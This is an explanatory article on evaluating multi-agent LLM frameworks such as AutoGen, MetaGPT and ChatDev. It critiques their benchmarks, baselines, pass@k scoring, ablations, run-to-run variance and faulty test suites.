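# Evaluating multi-agent LLM frameworks on end-to-end tasks: benchmarks, metrics and pitfalls

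## What the frameworks are and what a comparison of them compares

A multi-agent framework is software that runs several instances of a large language model as a team. It gives each instance a role, carries messages between them and executes the tools they call. AutoGen, CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev, four well-known early examples, date from 2023, and each came with a paper reporting that a team built this way does better than a single model or a rival system. These results are hard to interpret because the systems differ in their prompts, tools, stopping rules, computation and sometimes underlying model, and a single percentage combines the effects of all these differences.

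A language model takes in text and returns text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it cannot open a file or run a program. An agent is a program that calls the model in a loop. It sends the model the task along with a standing instruction, called the system prompt (for instance, "you are a Python programmer"). If the reply contains code or a search query, the program runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the loop reaches a limit.

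A framework adds more of these loops and connects them. The workflow is the arrangement of roles, steps, messages and stopping rules that the framework runs for a task, and the base model is the model that every agent calls. When MetaGPT uses only GPT-4, its product manager and architect are the same model given different instructions and documents, so they have the same expertise.

### One request through three designs

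Take the request "Create a snake game", one of the task prompts in the MetaGPT paper.

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal et al., 2023) treats the whole job as a conversation between agents. Each agent can receive a message and reply to it, and the reply can come from a language model, a person, a piece of code or some mixture. Two ready-made agents cover the common case. The assistant calls the model and replies to the request with a program. The user proxy stands in for the human and, with human input switched off, runs the program and returns the output or the error message. The assistant has built-in instructions to fix errors and write the code again. This goes on until the assistant sends an agreed stop word or the number of automatic replies reaches a cap. If the program is a snake game, the loop will catch crashes but probably not a snake that passes through walls. A developer who wants a designer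 and a tester has to add them, and can leave the order of speaking to a manager agent, which repeatedly picks a speaker, collects the reply and broadcasts it to the others.

*CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues) gives the human's part in the conversation to a second model. It starts from a one-line idea and two roles, such as a gamer and a Python programmer. A separate agent, the task specifier, rewrites the idea to make it more specific. In the paper's example, a trading bot for the stock market becomes a bot that trades a stock based on the sentiment of social media posts about it. The "AI user" then issues one instruction at a time, and the "AI assistant" answers with a solution and asks for the next instruction. If $M_t$ is the record of all instructions and solutions up to step $t$, the user derives its next instruction from the record, $I_{t+1} = U(M_t)$, and the assistant answers from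 the record plus that instruction, $S_{t+1} = A(M_t, I_{t+1})$.

Much of CAMEL's prompt text consists of prohibitions and format rules that address failures Li and colleagues observed. Assistants began giving instructions, repeated the instructions they received, or promised work and did none, and some pairs thanked each other endlessly. A session ends when the AI user outputs a marker for a finished task. Because of these failures, it also ends after three rounds without an instruction, when the assistant starts instructing, when either side reaches the model's token limit, or at 40 messages. The AI user alone decides that the task is finished, and the basic session has no step that runs the code. The code for the snake game is scattered across the conversation, and Li and colleagues had GPT-4 condense each conversation into one solution before judging it.

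*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge et al., 2023) replaces most of the conversation between agents with written documents. Five roles work in a fixed order modelled on a software company's standard procedures. The product manager expands the four-word request into a requirements document with goals, user stories and a survey of competing products. The architect uses this document to derive a list of files, the data structures and interfaces, and a diagram of which part calls which. The project manager turns each code file into a task, the engineer writes the files, and the QA engineer writes tests. All documents go into a shared pool. Each role subscribes to the kinds of document it needs and starts work only when it has all of them. The engineer also runs unit tests on its own code and debugs it, with at most three retries.

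*ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides software development into a fixed chain of design, coding and testing phases. Each step is a dialogue between an instructing and an assisting agent, prompted in the style of CAMEL. Only the agreed solutions pass from one phase to the next, and the assistant can ask for missing details before it answers.

### The layers behind a score

A finished game from any of these systems depends on at least six factors: the base model, the prompts, the tools, the workflow, the framework's code and default settings, and the amount of computation used. The framework papers contain small experiments in which one of these factors changes the result almost by itself.

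The base model is the most obvious influence on results other than the framework itself. Hong and colleagues ran the MetaGPT workflow on five software tasks with three different models. On a scale from 1 to 4 for working code, it averaged 3.8 with GPT-4, 2.8 with GPT-3.5 and 1.4 with DeepSeek Coder 33B, an open model. The gap between models is wide, though it comes from only five tasks.

Prompts and the code that handles replies can raise a benchmark score substantially without a second agent. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with tests, Hong and colleagues ran GPT-4 alone five times. It solved 72% of the problems on average, and 81% once a small parser extracted the program from the surrounding text. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from the parser, but rose from 36% to 58% when instructed to reply only in Python. The multi-agent framework MetaGPT scored 85.9%, so its lead over GPT-4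 alone is about 14 points, or about 5 if GPT-4 gets the parser.

Tools account for much of the remaining difference. Letting MetaGPT's engineer agent run its code and see the errors raised the HumanEval score by 4.2 points. Without that step, MetaGPT scores 81.7%, within a point of GPT-4 with a parser. This comparison is rough because it subtracts results from separate experiments, and HumanEval tasks are single functions, which need little from the product manager and architect roles. Still, the five roles themselves seem to add almost nothing on this benchmark.

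Wu and colleagues compared two workflows within the same framework, AutoGen, on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks in a text-only world. One team had a planner and an executor. The other added a third agent that supplies common-sense reminders when the team starts to repeat its mistakes, for example, that it must find and take an object before examining it. Over 134 tasks with GPT-3.5, adding the third agent improved performance by about 15% on average. Some of that gain may come from the reminders themselves, which a developer could have written into a single agent's prompt.

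Defaults are the layer that papers are least likely to report. Microsoft's guide for moving from AutoGen to its successor lists several differences in defaults. AutoGen's assistant makes one round of tool calls unless the developer raises a limit, while the successor's agent keeps calling tools until it can give a final answer. AutoGen's assistant also keeps the conversation history between invocations, which the successor's agent does not do by default. A developer could therefore carry over the model, prompts and tools unchanged and still get a different score.

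A published score measures the whole stack, and some frameworks' names specify much more of that stack than others. Wu and colleagues call AutoGen a generic framework and demonstrate it with six applications, from mathematics to chess. It is a toolkit, so "AutoGen's score" on the snake game means nothing until someone specifies the application, which could be the default pair of agents, a group chat with a tester, or even a copy of MetaGPT's five roles. MetaGPT as published includes a predefined workflow, so its name comes much closer to identifying a system.

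The difference matters whenever a table compares the two kinds. Hong and colleagues include LangChain, another toolkit, among the systems they compare with MetaGPT, and they give it a tool that runs Python. Its poor result is for that configuration. They say the competing systems could easily adopt procedures like MetaGPT's and improve. If that is right, their comparison is mostly between workflows, and the toolkits were tested without one.

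### Tasks, baselines, ablations and traces

An end-to-end task starts from a single request and is scored on the finished result, with no human help in between. The snake game qualifies if the agents work alone, but not if AutoGen's user proxy is set to pass the programs to a person for comments.

A baseline is the system that a new one is compared with. The most informative baseline here is a single agent with the same base model. Wu and colleagues built one for a program that answers supply-chain questions by writing code. In the team version, one agent writes the code and another checks that it is safe, while in the baseline one agent does both. On 100 tasks, half of them unsafe, using two agents improved the F1 score for spotting unsafe code (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5. Their ALFWorld experiment has a looser baseline,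 ReAct, a method in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting. ReAct's code supported neither GPT-3.5-turbo nor GPT-4, so it ran on the older text-davinci-003. Any difference between ReAct and the AutoGen teams could therefore come from the workflow, the model or both.

An ablation removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. When Hong and colleagues removed roles from MetaGPT, the engineer alone scored 1.0 out of 4 for working code, while the engineer with a product manager, architect and project manager scored 4.0. However, these averages cover only two tasks, and the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39 as roles were added. The ablation therefore doesn't separate the architect's contribution from the effect of spending about 50% more in some other way.

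A trace is the full log of a run, including every message, tool call and result. The worked example in the MetaGPT paper shows why a reader might want one. The user asks for an app "such that you can draw an image with it", but the requirements document describes a colour meter that reports RGB values, and includes a survey of five rival colour pickers. The code file shown is also for a colour picker, yet the finished product is called "Drawing App". The excerpts may come from two different runs, or the product manager agent may have misread the request and the other agents followed it. Readers could check this if they had the trace.

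### The frameworks in late 2026

Repeating the 2023 comparisons today would mean testing different software under some of the same names. AutoGen is now in maintenance mode. According to its *AutoGen* page, Microsoft will add no new features, is leaving the project to its community and directs new users to Microsoft Agent Framework. The new framework merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, another Microsoft toolkit, and Microsoft (2026) announced its version 1.0 on 3 April.

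ChatDev has changed from a virtual software company into a toolkit. Its publisher, OpenBMB, released version 2.0 on 7 January 2026 and moved the original system to a legacy branch. The new version is a general platform on which users assemble their own agent teams without writing code, as OpenBMB's *ChatDev 2.0 Release* explains. A 2026 score under ChatDev's name therefore raises the same questions as one for AutoGen.

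DeepWisdom, the company that makes MetaGPT, turned the framework into a commercial product called MGX and then into Atoms, which it markets as a way to build a whole business from a description. As of May 2026, the open-source code had not changed since 21 January, according to beam's *Is FoundationAgents/MetaGPT still actively maintained?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks software projects.

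Model companies have also begun to build teams of agents into their own products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an experimental feature, off by default, in which a lead session starts teammates, and they all share a task list and message one another directly. Anthropic's documentation warns that a team uses significantly more tokens than a single session, and recommends a single session for sequential work or edits to the same file. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* lists these teams alongside three other arrangements: subagents, which do a side task and report back to the session that started them; agent view, a screen where the user assigns independent tasks to background sessions and checks on them later; and dynamic workflows, in which a script contains the plan.

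These products blur the layers further. Unless the user specifies a team, the model decides how many teammates to start and sometimes uses subagents instead, so part of the workflow comes from the base model and can change from run to run. Teammates can also run on different models. Claude Code starts teammates only in interactive sessions, so a benchmark script that runs it in non-interactive mode will measure ordinary subagents at most, even with the team feature switched on.

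## Scoring by tests and answer keys

Many of the best-known results for multi-agent frameworks come from automatic scoring. For a coding task, a script runs the delivered program against tests that were hidden from the system while it worked, and counts the problem as solved only if every test passes. For a question, a script compares the final answer with a stored key. Automatic scoring is cheap to run, and the score doesn't depend on the preferences of human or model judges. But it measures only the finished result, not how many agents, drafts and retries went into it.

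### How pass@k works

Generated code needs tests because comparing its text with a reference solution doesn't work. Two correct programs may share hardly any lines, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) found that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did. The paper therefore introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Each problem gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, such as add up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list.

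Their measure is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ generated programs passes all the tests. Generating exactly $k$ programs per problem and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues generate a larger number $n$, count the $c$ programs that pass, and average over the $N$ problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_i}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

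The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ programs that contain only failures. Suppose a model writes five programs for a problem and two of them pass. For $k=1$ the formula gives $1-3/5=0.4$. For $k=2$ there are ten possible pairs, three of which consist of two failures, so the formula gives $1-3/10=0.7$. If a second problem had no passing program, it would score zero, and the average pass@2 over the two problems would be 0.35. The formula is unbiased, whereas computing $1-(1-0.4)^2=0.64$ from the success rate of 0.4 gives a result that is too low on average, because it allows the same failed program to be drawn twice.

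Pass@k for $k$ above 1 measures success for a user who already has the hidden tests and can use them to pick out a program that passes. Chen and colleagues found that Codex-S, an early code model, solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 77.5% when the tests were used to select the best of 100. Selecting among the 100 by the model's own probabilities solved 44.5%.

Framework papers mostly report pass@1, which for a multi-agent team scores a single submitted program, even if the agents revised it first. MetaGPT's engineer agent, for example, can test and repair its code before submitting it. This is fair as long as the benchmark's own tests stay hidden from the agents, but a greedy baseline is a single model call, with no chance to test and repair the code.

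### MetaGPT's lead over GPT-4

MetaGPT scored 85.9% on HumanEval with GPT-4 and 87.7% on MBPP, a collection of entry-level Python problems of which the experiment used 427. In their conference slides, Hong and colleagues describe the HumanEval result as a 28.2% relative improvement over GPT-4. This implies a baseline of 67.0% (85.9 / 1.282), the score OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023. They used the published score because the field had accepted it, although their own reruns of GPT-4, in the paper's appendix, all scored higher.

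Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured an even higher score for GPT-4 on HumanEval, 88.4%, with one program per problem and no team of agents. MetaGPT's lead depends almost entirely on which of these scores it is compared with.

| GPT-4 baseline on HumanEval | Score | MetaGPT's lead in points | Relative lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published figure | 67.0% | 18.9 | 28.2% |
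| Hong and colleagues, plain prompt, mean of five runs | 72.4% | 13.5 | 18.6% |
| The same, told to reply only in Python | 80.0% | 5.9 | 7.4% |
| The same, with a parser to extract the code | 81.2% | 4.7 | 5.8% |
| Liu and colleagues, one program per problem | 88.4% | −2.5 | −2.8% |

The last row doesn't show that MetaGPT's workflow makes GPT-4 worse, because the prompts differ, the versions of GPT-4 may differ, and 2.5 points on this benchmark is about four problems. But the 28.2% clearly doesn't measure what the team adds, since most of it disappears with a better prompt or a parser.

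Part of MetaGPT's remaining lead comes from running and repairing the code. That step added 4.2 points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP, where MetaGPT scores 82.3% without it. A single agent can also run and repair code in a loop, but the GPT-4 baseline had no code runner. The fairest comparison would have been with GPT-4 using the same code runner and equally careful prompts. The paper reports no prompt-by-prompt reruns for MBPP like those for HumanEval, so it is harder to say how much of the MBPP lead would remain.

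### AutoGen's six applications

Wu and colleagues built six applications with AutoGen and evaluated each with its own test. The largest test used 5,000 problems, and the smallest was a demonstration.

| Application | Test cases | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5,000 problems, and a separate run on 120 hard ones | GPT-4 alone; on the 120, also other systems | 69.48% against 55.18% on the 5,000 |
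| Answering questions from documents | Natural Questions, a public set | A retrieval system's published score; a version without repeated retrieval | Repeated retrieval helped |
| Household tasks in text (ALFWorld) | 134 tasks | ReAct on an older model; a team without the reminder agent | About 15% gain from the reminder agent |
| Supply-chain coding | 100 tasks | One agent doing both jobs | F1 for unsafe code up 8% (GPT-4) or 35% (GPT-3.5) |
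| Group chat | 12 tasks written by hand | A speaker-selection prompt without role play | More successes with fewer model calls |
| Chess | Demonstration | A version without the agent that checks moves | Illegal moves disrupted games without it |

The largest gain is in mathematics, where AutoGen beat plain GPT-4 by 14.3 points on 5,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions with fixed answers. Sampling error is only about 1.3 points either way, so chance can't explain the gap. AutoGen could write Python, run it with an algebra library already installed, and read the result, while plain GPT-4 had to answer without tools. Only one of AutoGen's two agents calls a language model here, which makes the system very close to a single agent with a code tool. The result is therefore good evidence that the tool helps.

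ChatGPT with its Code Interpreter and LangChain's Python agent were the more informative rivals because both could also run code. Wu and colleagues tested them only on the smaller set, which has 20 problems of the hardest level from each of six categories, excluding geometry. AutoGen also came first on this set, but with 120 problems, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. They left ChatGPT out of the full run because of its hourly message limit, and left out LangChain's agent and a multi-agent debate system because both had done worse than GPT-4 alone on the smaller set.

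They also tried two problems three times each and recorded why systems failed. AutoGen got five of its six tries right and ChatGPT with Code Interpreter got two. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, got none, because it wrote code that never printed its result. In preliminary trials, MetaGPT mostly responded to a mathematics problem by starting to develop software for it. These failures come from the systems' default behavior, and a developer could probably fix AutoGPT's by adding a line to the prompt. They are useful to someone choosing software to use unmodified, but much less useful for judging whether teams reason better than single agents.

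### GAIA, Magentic-One and OWL

Function-writing and competition mathematics test only some of the skills a general assistant needs. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that people find easy to understand but tedious to answer. One asks for the actual enrolment of a clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90, and the hard part is finding the right page. Other questions come with a spreadsheet, image or recording. Level 1 questions need at most about five steps and one tool, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps and several tools, and Level 3 questions can need any number of steps and tools.

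Each question in the benchmark by Mialon and colleagues has one short answer, and the scorer normalizes the format of a system's response before checking for a near-exact match. The answer to one Level 3 question is "White; 5876", an astronaut's surname and the number of minutes he spent in space. A system that names the right astronaut but is off by one minute gets no credit. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly. Mialon and colleagues kept the answers to 300 questions private for a leaderboard and published the rest as a validation set.

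Magentic-One is a team of five agents that runs on AutoGen. An orchestrator plans the work and keeps written ledgers of facts and progress, while the others browse the web, read files, write code and execute it. *Magentic-One* (2024) reports a score of 32.33% on GAIA's private test with GPT-4o. Switching to o1-preview, a model trained for longer reasoning, for the coding and part of the orchestrator's work raised the score by 5.7 points to 38.00%. Three rival entries that also used GPT-4o scored between 33.3% and 38.2%. The margins of error are more than 5 points either way, so the order of these systems means little.

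The comparison lacks a single GPT-4o agent with the same tools. The published table includes GPT-4 alone at 6.67% and GPT-4 with plugins at 14.60%, but the rise to 32.33% reflects a newer model, better tools and a team of agents together. The ablations on the validation set come closer to isolating the workflow's effect. Replacing the orchestrator with AutoGen's ordinary group chat, which only picks the next speaker, lowered performance by 31%. The worker agents and tools stayed the same, so this is fairly good evidence that planning and progress tracking helped, though the simpler version may also have used less computation.

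Removing any one worker agent lowered the score by between 21% and 39%. This result is harder to interpret because removing the web agent also removes the browser. The remaining agents sometimes compensated for what was missing. For example, without the coder and terminal, the file-reading agent read a program and worked out its output by reasoning.

The developers also suggest that Magentic-One competes better on hard tasks than on easy ones, because the overhead of a team is worthwhile on long jobs. The GAIA figures don't support this. The version with o1-preview beat the leading entry by about 1 point on Level 1 and trailed it by about 4 points on Levels 2 and 3. The evidence is stronger on AssistantBench, a set of 214 time-consuming web questions, where the GPT-4o version trailed on easy tasks and led on hard ones.

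OWL, a 2025 system from the CAMEL researchers, scored 69.7% on GAIA, nearly double Magentic-One's best score. But OWL's score comes from the validation set, whose answers are public, and OWL used a different base model, so the comparison can't show that CAMEL's approach is better than AutoGen's.

The software around a model can change its GAIA score a great deal or hardly at all, even when the questions and model stay the same. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project, ran two agent programs on the 165 validation questions. On its *GAIA Benchmark* page, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a high reasoning setting scores 64.2% in one program and 35.8% in the other, while GPT-4.1 scores 49.7% and 50.3%. Each figure is from one run, but the 28-point gap is far too large to be explained by variation between runs alone.

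By 2026 systems had caught up with people on this test. The top entry on the official *GAIA Leaderboard*, dated 3 June 2026, scores 93.36%, slightly above the human score of 92%. The system, which combines models from several companies, answered 281 of 301 questions correctly, according to its developers' report, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026). The leaderboard's maintainers have closed its validation section because they no longer consider it informative.

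### Small tasks, saturation and leaked answers

A pass rate doesn't measure redundant messages, coordination or recovery when one agent gets stuck, so Meiklejohn (2026) argues in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7* that running a team on a benchmark such as HumanEval means "measuring the wrong thing". This goes a little too far, because someone who wants a working function has no reason to care how well the agents coordinated, and a shared test is a good way to find out whether a team delivers more. HumanEval's functions, however, are too short to divide among roles, so a tie there is weak evidence about larger projects, and a win probably comes from prompts or testing.

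Saturation makes such wins harder to see. If GPT-4 alone solves 88.4% of HumanEval, a team can add at most 11.6 points, or 19 problems, and some of those may be faulty. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), evaluations designed to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. Newer tests are designed to leave more room for improvement and require more than a short answer. *Gaia2 Leaderboard* tasks, for example, include deadlines, changing environments and collaboration with other agents.

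Leakage occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's problems or solutions in training. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval's problems by hand to avoid this, because their training data covered a large fraction of GitHub, where solutions to existing programming contests were already available. They released the problems publicly in 2021, so later models could have trained on them. When a team and a single agent share a base model, leakage raises both scores, so it doesn't automatically favour the team, but it leaves fewer unsolved problems on which the two could differ. It also makes comparisons unreliable when the base models differ.

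Agents with a browser can also find published answers during the test. GAIA's private answers reduce this risk, and the developers of the leading system in 2026 say they also blocked it from accessing the benchmark's datasets.

Developers can fit a system to a benchmark without any leak, by fixing the failures they see. Magentic-One's developers checked for this on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. They split the tasks in two, debugged their system on one part and ran the other part only once. The system solved 35.1% of the first part and 30.5% of the second, and they attribute the difference to at least mild over-fitting.

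### Faulty tests and keys

A program can pass every test and still be wrong. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT had to write a function that returns the common elements of two lists in sorted order. The function sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't keep the order, but it happened to pass HumanEval's few tests.

To find such cases, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 30 difficult inputs per problem, altered these automatically to produce many more, and compared each program's output with that of a corrected reference solution. By their count, this raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests now beat it. MetaGPT's 85.9% comes from the original tests. Its score on the stricter ones would probably be lower,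 though a system that tests its own code might lose less than GPT-4 did.

Liu and colleagues also found defects in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, or 11% of the problems. One function for checking dates rejects 31 December 1999 because of a missing pair of brackets. None of the original tests exposed that error, so it didn't necessarily distort earlier scores, but anyone who generates new tests from the faulty solution will mark correct programs as wrong.

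Agent benchmarks can go wrong in more places because they also need websites, files and tools. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) sorts their defects by location, with separate categories for the reference solution, the scoring script and the task's instructions. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) estimate how large the effects are. They checked whether the tasks in ten popular benchmarks could be solved only by a system with the ability in question, and whether a positive score meant that the system had solved the task. Seven of the ten had problems with the first condition, and seven with the second.

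Some scoring errors are larger than most reported differences between frameworks. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that returns only empty replies succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks, because the scorer counts an empty reply as correct when a request is deliberately impossible. An agent using GPT-4o scored 35%. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstates the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, weak tests make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. String-matching faults in WebArena inflate scores by 5.2%, which matters when comparing Magentic-One, at 32.8%, with two rivals that score within three percentage points of it.

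Scorers can also reject correct answers. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unstated assumptions about answer format lowered scores by 5.3%. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 runs that five benchmarks scored as failures, checking whether the scorer or the task was at fault before diagnosing the agent.

GAIA's short answer keys and explicit format rules avoid some of these problems, but its dependence on the live web is a weakness. Zhu and colleagues advise against tasks that rely on websites that keep changing, since a page can move or change after someone writes the key.

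### Variation between runs

The same system can also score differently each time it is run on the same questions. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and an early difference can change the steps an agent takes later. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran single coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times in each of twelve configurations, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's randomness to zero didn't remove the variation, because the software and hardware that run the model also introduce small differences.

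A gain of 2 or 3 points from one run of each system is therefore weak evidence, and many of the gaps reported in this literature are of this kind. Teams make more model calls per task, so their scores may vary even more, although these experiments didn't test that. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) points out that GAIA results also vary because agents retrieve live web results and chain many steps together, so an agent can get the same question right once and wrong the next time.

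The order of runs can also affect results. If one system has to install a missing library, the next one finds it already installed. To prevent this, Magentic-One's developers started every task in a fresh container.

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed, alongside pass@k. With two passing programs out of five, only one of the ten possible pairs has two successes, so pass^2 is 0.1, while pass@2 is 0.7. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average. In five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should care most about how often it succeeds every time.

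In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%. A single run's score therefore depended more on chance than on the configuration. The official GAIA leaderboard makes this problem worse by listing only each system's best run, which favours teams that can submit often.

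A consistent agent can still be inaccurate. Princeton's reliability page for GAIA, *Benchmark*, scores agents on outcome consistency, meaning how much their repeated runs agree. The most accurate agent (79.2%) and the least accurate (12.9%) both score 0.84, the latter presumably because it fails the same questions every time.

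## Scoring whole programs: does it run, is it complete

A HumanEval test works because the problem specifies a function's name, inputs and result, which a prompt like "Create a snake game" does not. One system may write a single file that opens a window, and another may write a web page in five files. Both games may be good, but a test written for one would fail on the other. Qian and colleagues decided against pass@k for ChatDev's programs because it is often impractical to write tests for software with complex interfaces or frequent user input. Testing functions one at a time would also miss faults between files. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build software from scratch, points out that a whole project needs consistency across its files and coherent design decisions.

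The early framework papers used simpler measures, such as whether the program runs, whether parts of it are visibly unfinished and how much repair it needs. MetaGPT's paper ranks MetaGPT above ChatDev on such measures, while ChatDev's paper ranks them in the opposite order.

### MetaGPT's SoftwareDev comparison

Hong and colleagues collected 70 software tasks, called SoftwareDev, and used seven of them to compare MetaGPT with other frameworks. Five are games (snake, brick breaker, 2048, Flappy Bird and a tank battle). The other two are a small customer database and a program that displays an uploaded Excel file. Hong and colleagues describe the seven as randomly selected, but they are also the first seven in the paper's list of examples. The harder tasks further down the list, such as transcribing music with a neural network, are not among them.

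People rated each program's executability as 1 (doesn't work), 2 (runs but is imperfect), 3 (nearly perfect) or 4 (flawless). Hong and colleagues also counted manual corrections, usually of up to three lines each, for problems such as a failed import or a wrong class name.

| Average per program | ChatDev | MetaGPT without running its code | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executability (1 to 4) | 2.25 | 3.67 | 3.75 |
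| Manual corrections | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Running time in seconds | 762 | 503 | 541 |
| Tokens | 19,292 | 24,613 | 31,255 |
| Lines of code | 77.5 | 194.6 | 251.4 |

The middle column shows MetaGPT's results without the step in which the engineer agent runs its code. This version needed almost as many corrections as ChatDev, so most of MetaGPT's lead on corrections comes from that step. MetaGPT already led on executability without it.

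An appendix gives executability scores for each task. MetaGPT beat ChatDev on six of the seven tasks and tied on the Excel program, averaging 3.9 to ChatDev's 2.1. The main table instead gives 3.75 and 2.25, which can't be averages of seven whole-number ratings, so it must use several ratings per task or a different set of tasks. MetaGPT leads clearly in both, but Hong and colleagues don't report how many people rated the programs or whether the raters knew which system had written each one, and both could affect a subjective rating like "nearly perfect".

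The MetaGPT paper also reports results for all 70 tasks, but only for MetaGPT without the code-running step. Average executability was 3.36 across all 70 and 3.67 on the comparison tasks, which therefore seem to have been somewhat easier than the rest. The average number of corrections was only 0.51, but this excludes every program that scored 1, and those would have needed the most repair.

### Tokens per line of code

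MetaGPT used 62% more tokens per program than ChatDev. Hong and colleagues nevertheless present it as the more efficient system, using a measure they call productivity. It divides the tokens used by the lines of code written, so a lower number is better:

$$\text{MetaGPT: } \frac{31{,}255}{251.4} \approx 124.3 \qquad\qquad \text{ChatDev: } \frac{19{,}292}{77.5} \approx 248.9$$

Tokens per line wrongly treats lines of code as the product. If every line of ChatDev's average program were split in two, the program would have 155 lines at 124.5 tokens each, which matches MetaGPT's tokens per line. But it would do the same thing as before and would have taken just as many tokens to generate. People rated MetaGPT's programs higher, and some of its extra lines may add features, but tokens per line can't distinguish features from padding.

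In another experiment, Hong and colleagues replaced short prompts for five tasks with more detailed ones. MetaGPT's programs grew from 178 to 257 lines and tokens per line fell from 163.8 to 118.0, a large improvement in "productivity". But executability rose only from 3.8 to 4.0, and manual corrections increased from 1.2 to 1.6.

A newer experiment shows more clearly that programs of similar length can differ greatly in how well they work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDev*, present a team of five agents that builds software from detailed use cases. When they removed the agent that tests the code, the programs stayed almost the same length, at 409 lines instead of 416, but the share of tests passed fell from 47.2% to 13.9%. Yet they still use tokens per line to measure productivity. In the one setting where TraceDev used more tokens than ChatDev (109,541 against 98,766), they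 argue that it was more productive because it used 268 tokens per line, compared with about 320 for ChatDev.

### Removing roles from MetaGPT

Hong and colleagues' role ablation also covers the combinations between the engineer alone and the full team.

| Roles | Executability | Manual corrections | Lines of code | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1.0 | 10 | 83 | $0.92 |
| Engineer, product manager | 2.0 | 6.5 | 112 | $1.06 |
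| Engineer, product manager, architect | 2.5 | 4.0 | 143 | $1.20 |
| Engineer, product manager, project manager | 2.0 | 3.5 | 205 | $1.25 |
| All four | 4.0 | 2.5 | 191 | $1.39 |

With only two tasks, a one-step change in one program's rating moves average executability by half a point. Adding the architect to the engineer and product manager raises it by only that much. Adding the project manager instead leaves it unchanged, but adding both raises it by two points. The two roles may work well together, or the result may be chance. The number of manual corrections is slightly more convincing evidence because it falls every time a role is added.

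In the last row, the full team's programs scored 4.0, which is supposed to mean flawless, but needed 2.5 corrections on average. The raters may have scored the programs after someone had repaired them, in which case executability doesn't measure what the system delivers without human help.

The first row isn't a fair single-agent baseline either, because MetaGPT's engineer normally works from a finished design and a list of files, and here it had neither. An agent prompted to do the whole job might do much better.

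### ChatDev's four measures

Qian and colleagues evaluated ChatDev on a much larger set of tasks, the Software Requirement Description Dataset (SRDD). It contains 1,200 short descriptions of programs, 30 in each of 40 categories, which a language model generated from existing software descriptions and people then refined. One asks for an action game in which the player shoots waves of enemies. The evaluation has four measures:

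- *Completeness* is the percentage of programs that contain no "placeholder" code, meaning stubs left to be filled in later.
- *Executability* is the percentage of programs that compile and run directly.
- *Consistency* is the similarity between the description and the code. A model converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two, with comments removed from the code first.
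- *Quality* is the product of the other three.

All the systems ran on GPT-3.5. GPT-Engineer is a single agent that writes the whole project in one step.

| System | Completeness | Executability | Consistency | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Engineer | 0.502 | 0.358 | 0.789 | 0.142 |
| MetaGPT | 0.483 | 0.415 | 0.760 | 0.152 |
| ChatDev | 0.560 | 0.880 | 0.802 | 0.395 |

ChatDev's quality score is 2.6 times MetaGPT's, and nearly all of the difference comes from executability, where ChatDev scores 2.1 times as high. Consistency hardly affects the ranking because all three systems score between 0.76 and 0.80 on it. The consistency score can probably show that a program is about chess, but not whether the knight moves correctly.

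Qian and colleagues' quality score is also a product of averages, so it doesn't measure the share of programs that are good in every respect, though it is easy to misread that way. The averages don't show how many of the complete programs also run. If 56% of ChatDev's programs are complete and 88% run, anywhere from 44% to 56% could do both. For MetaGPT the range is 0% to 41%.

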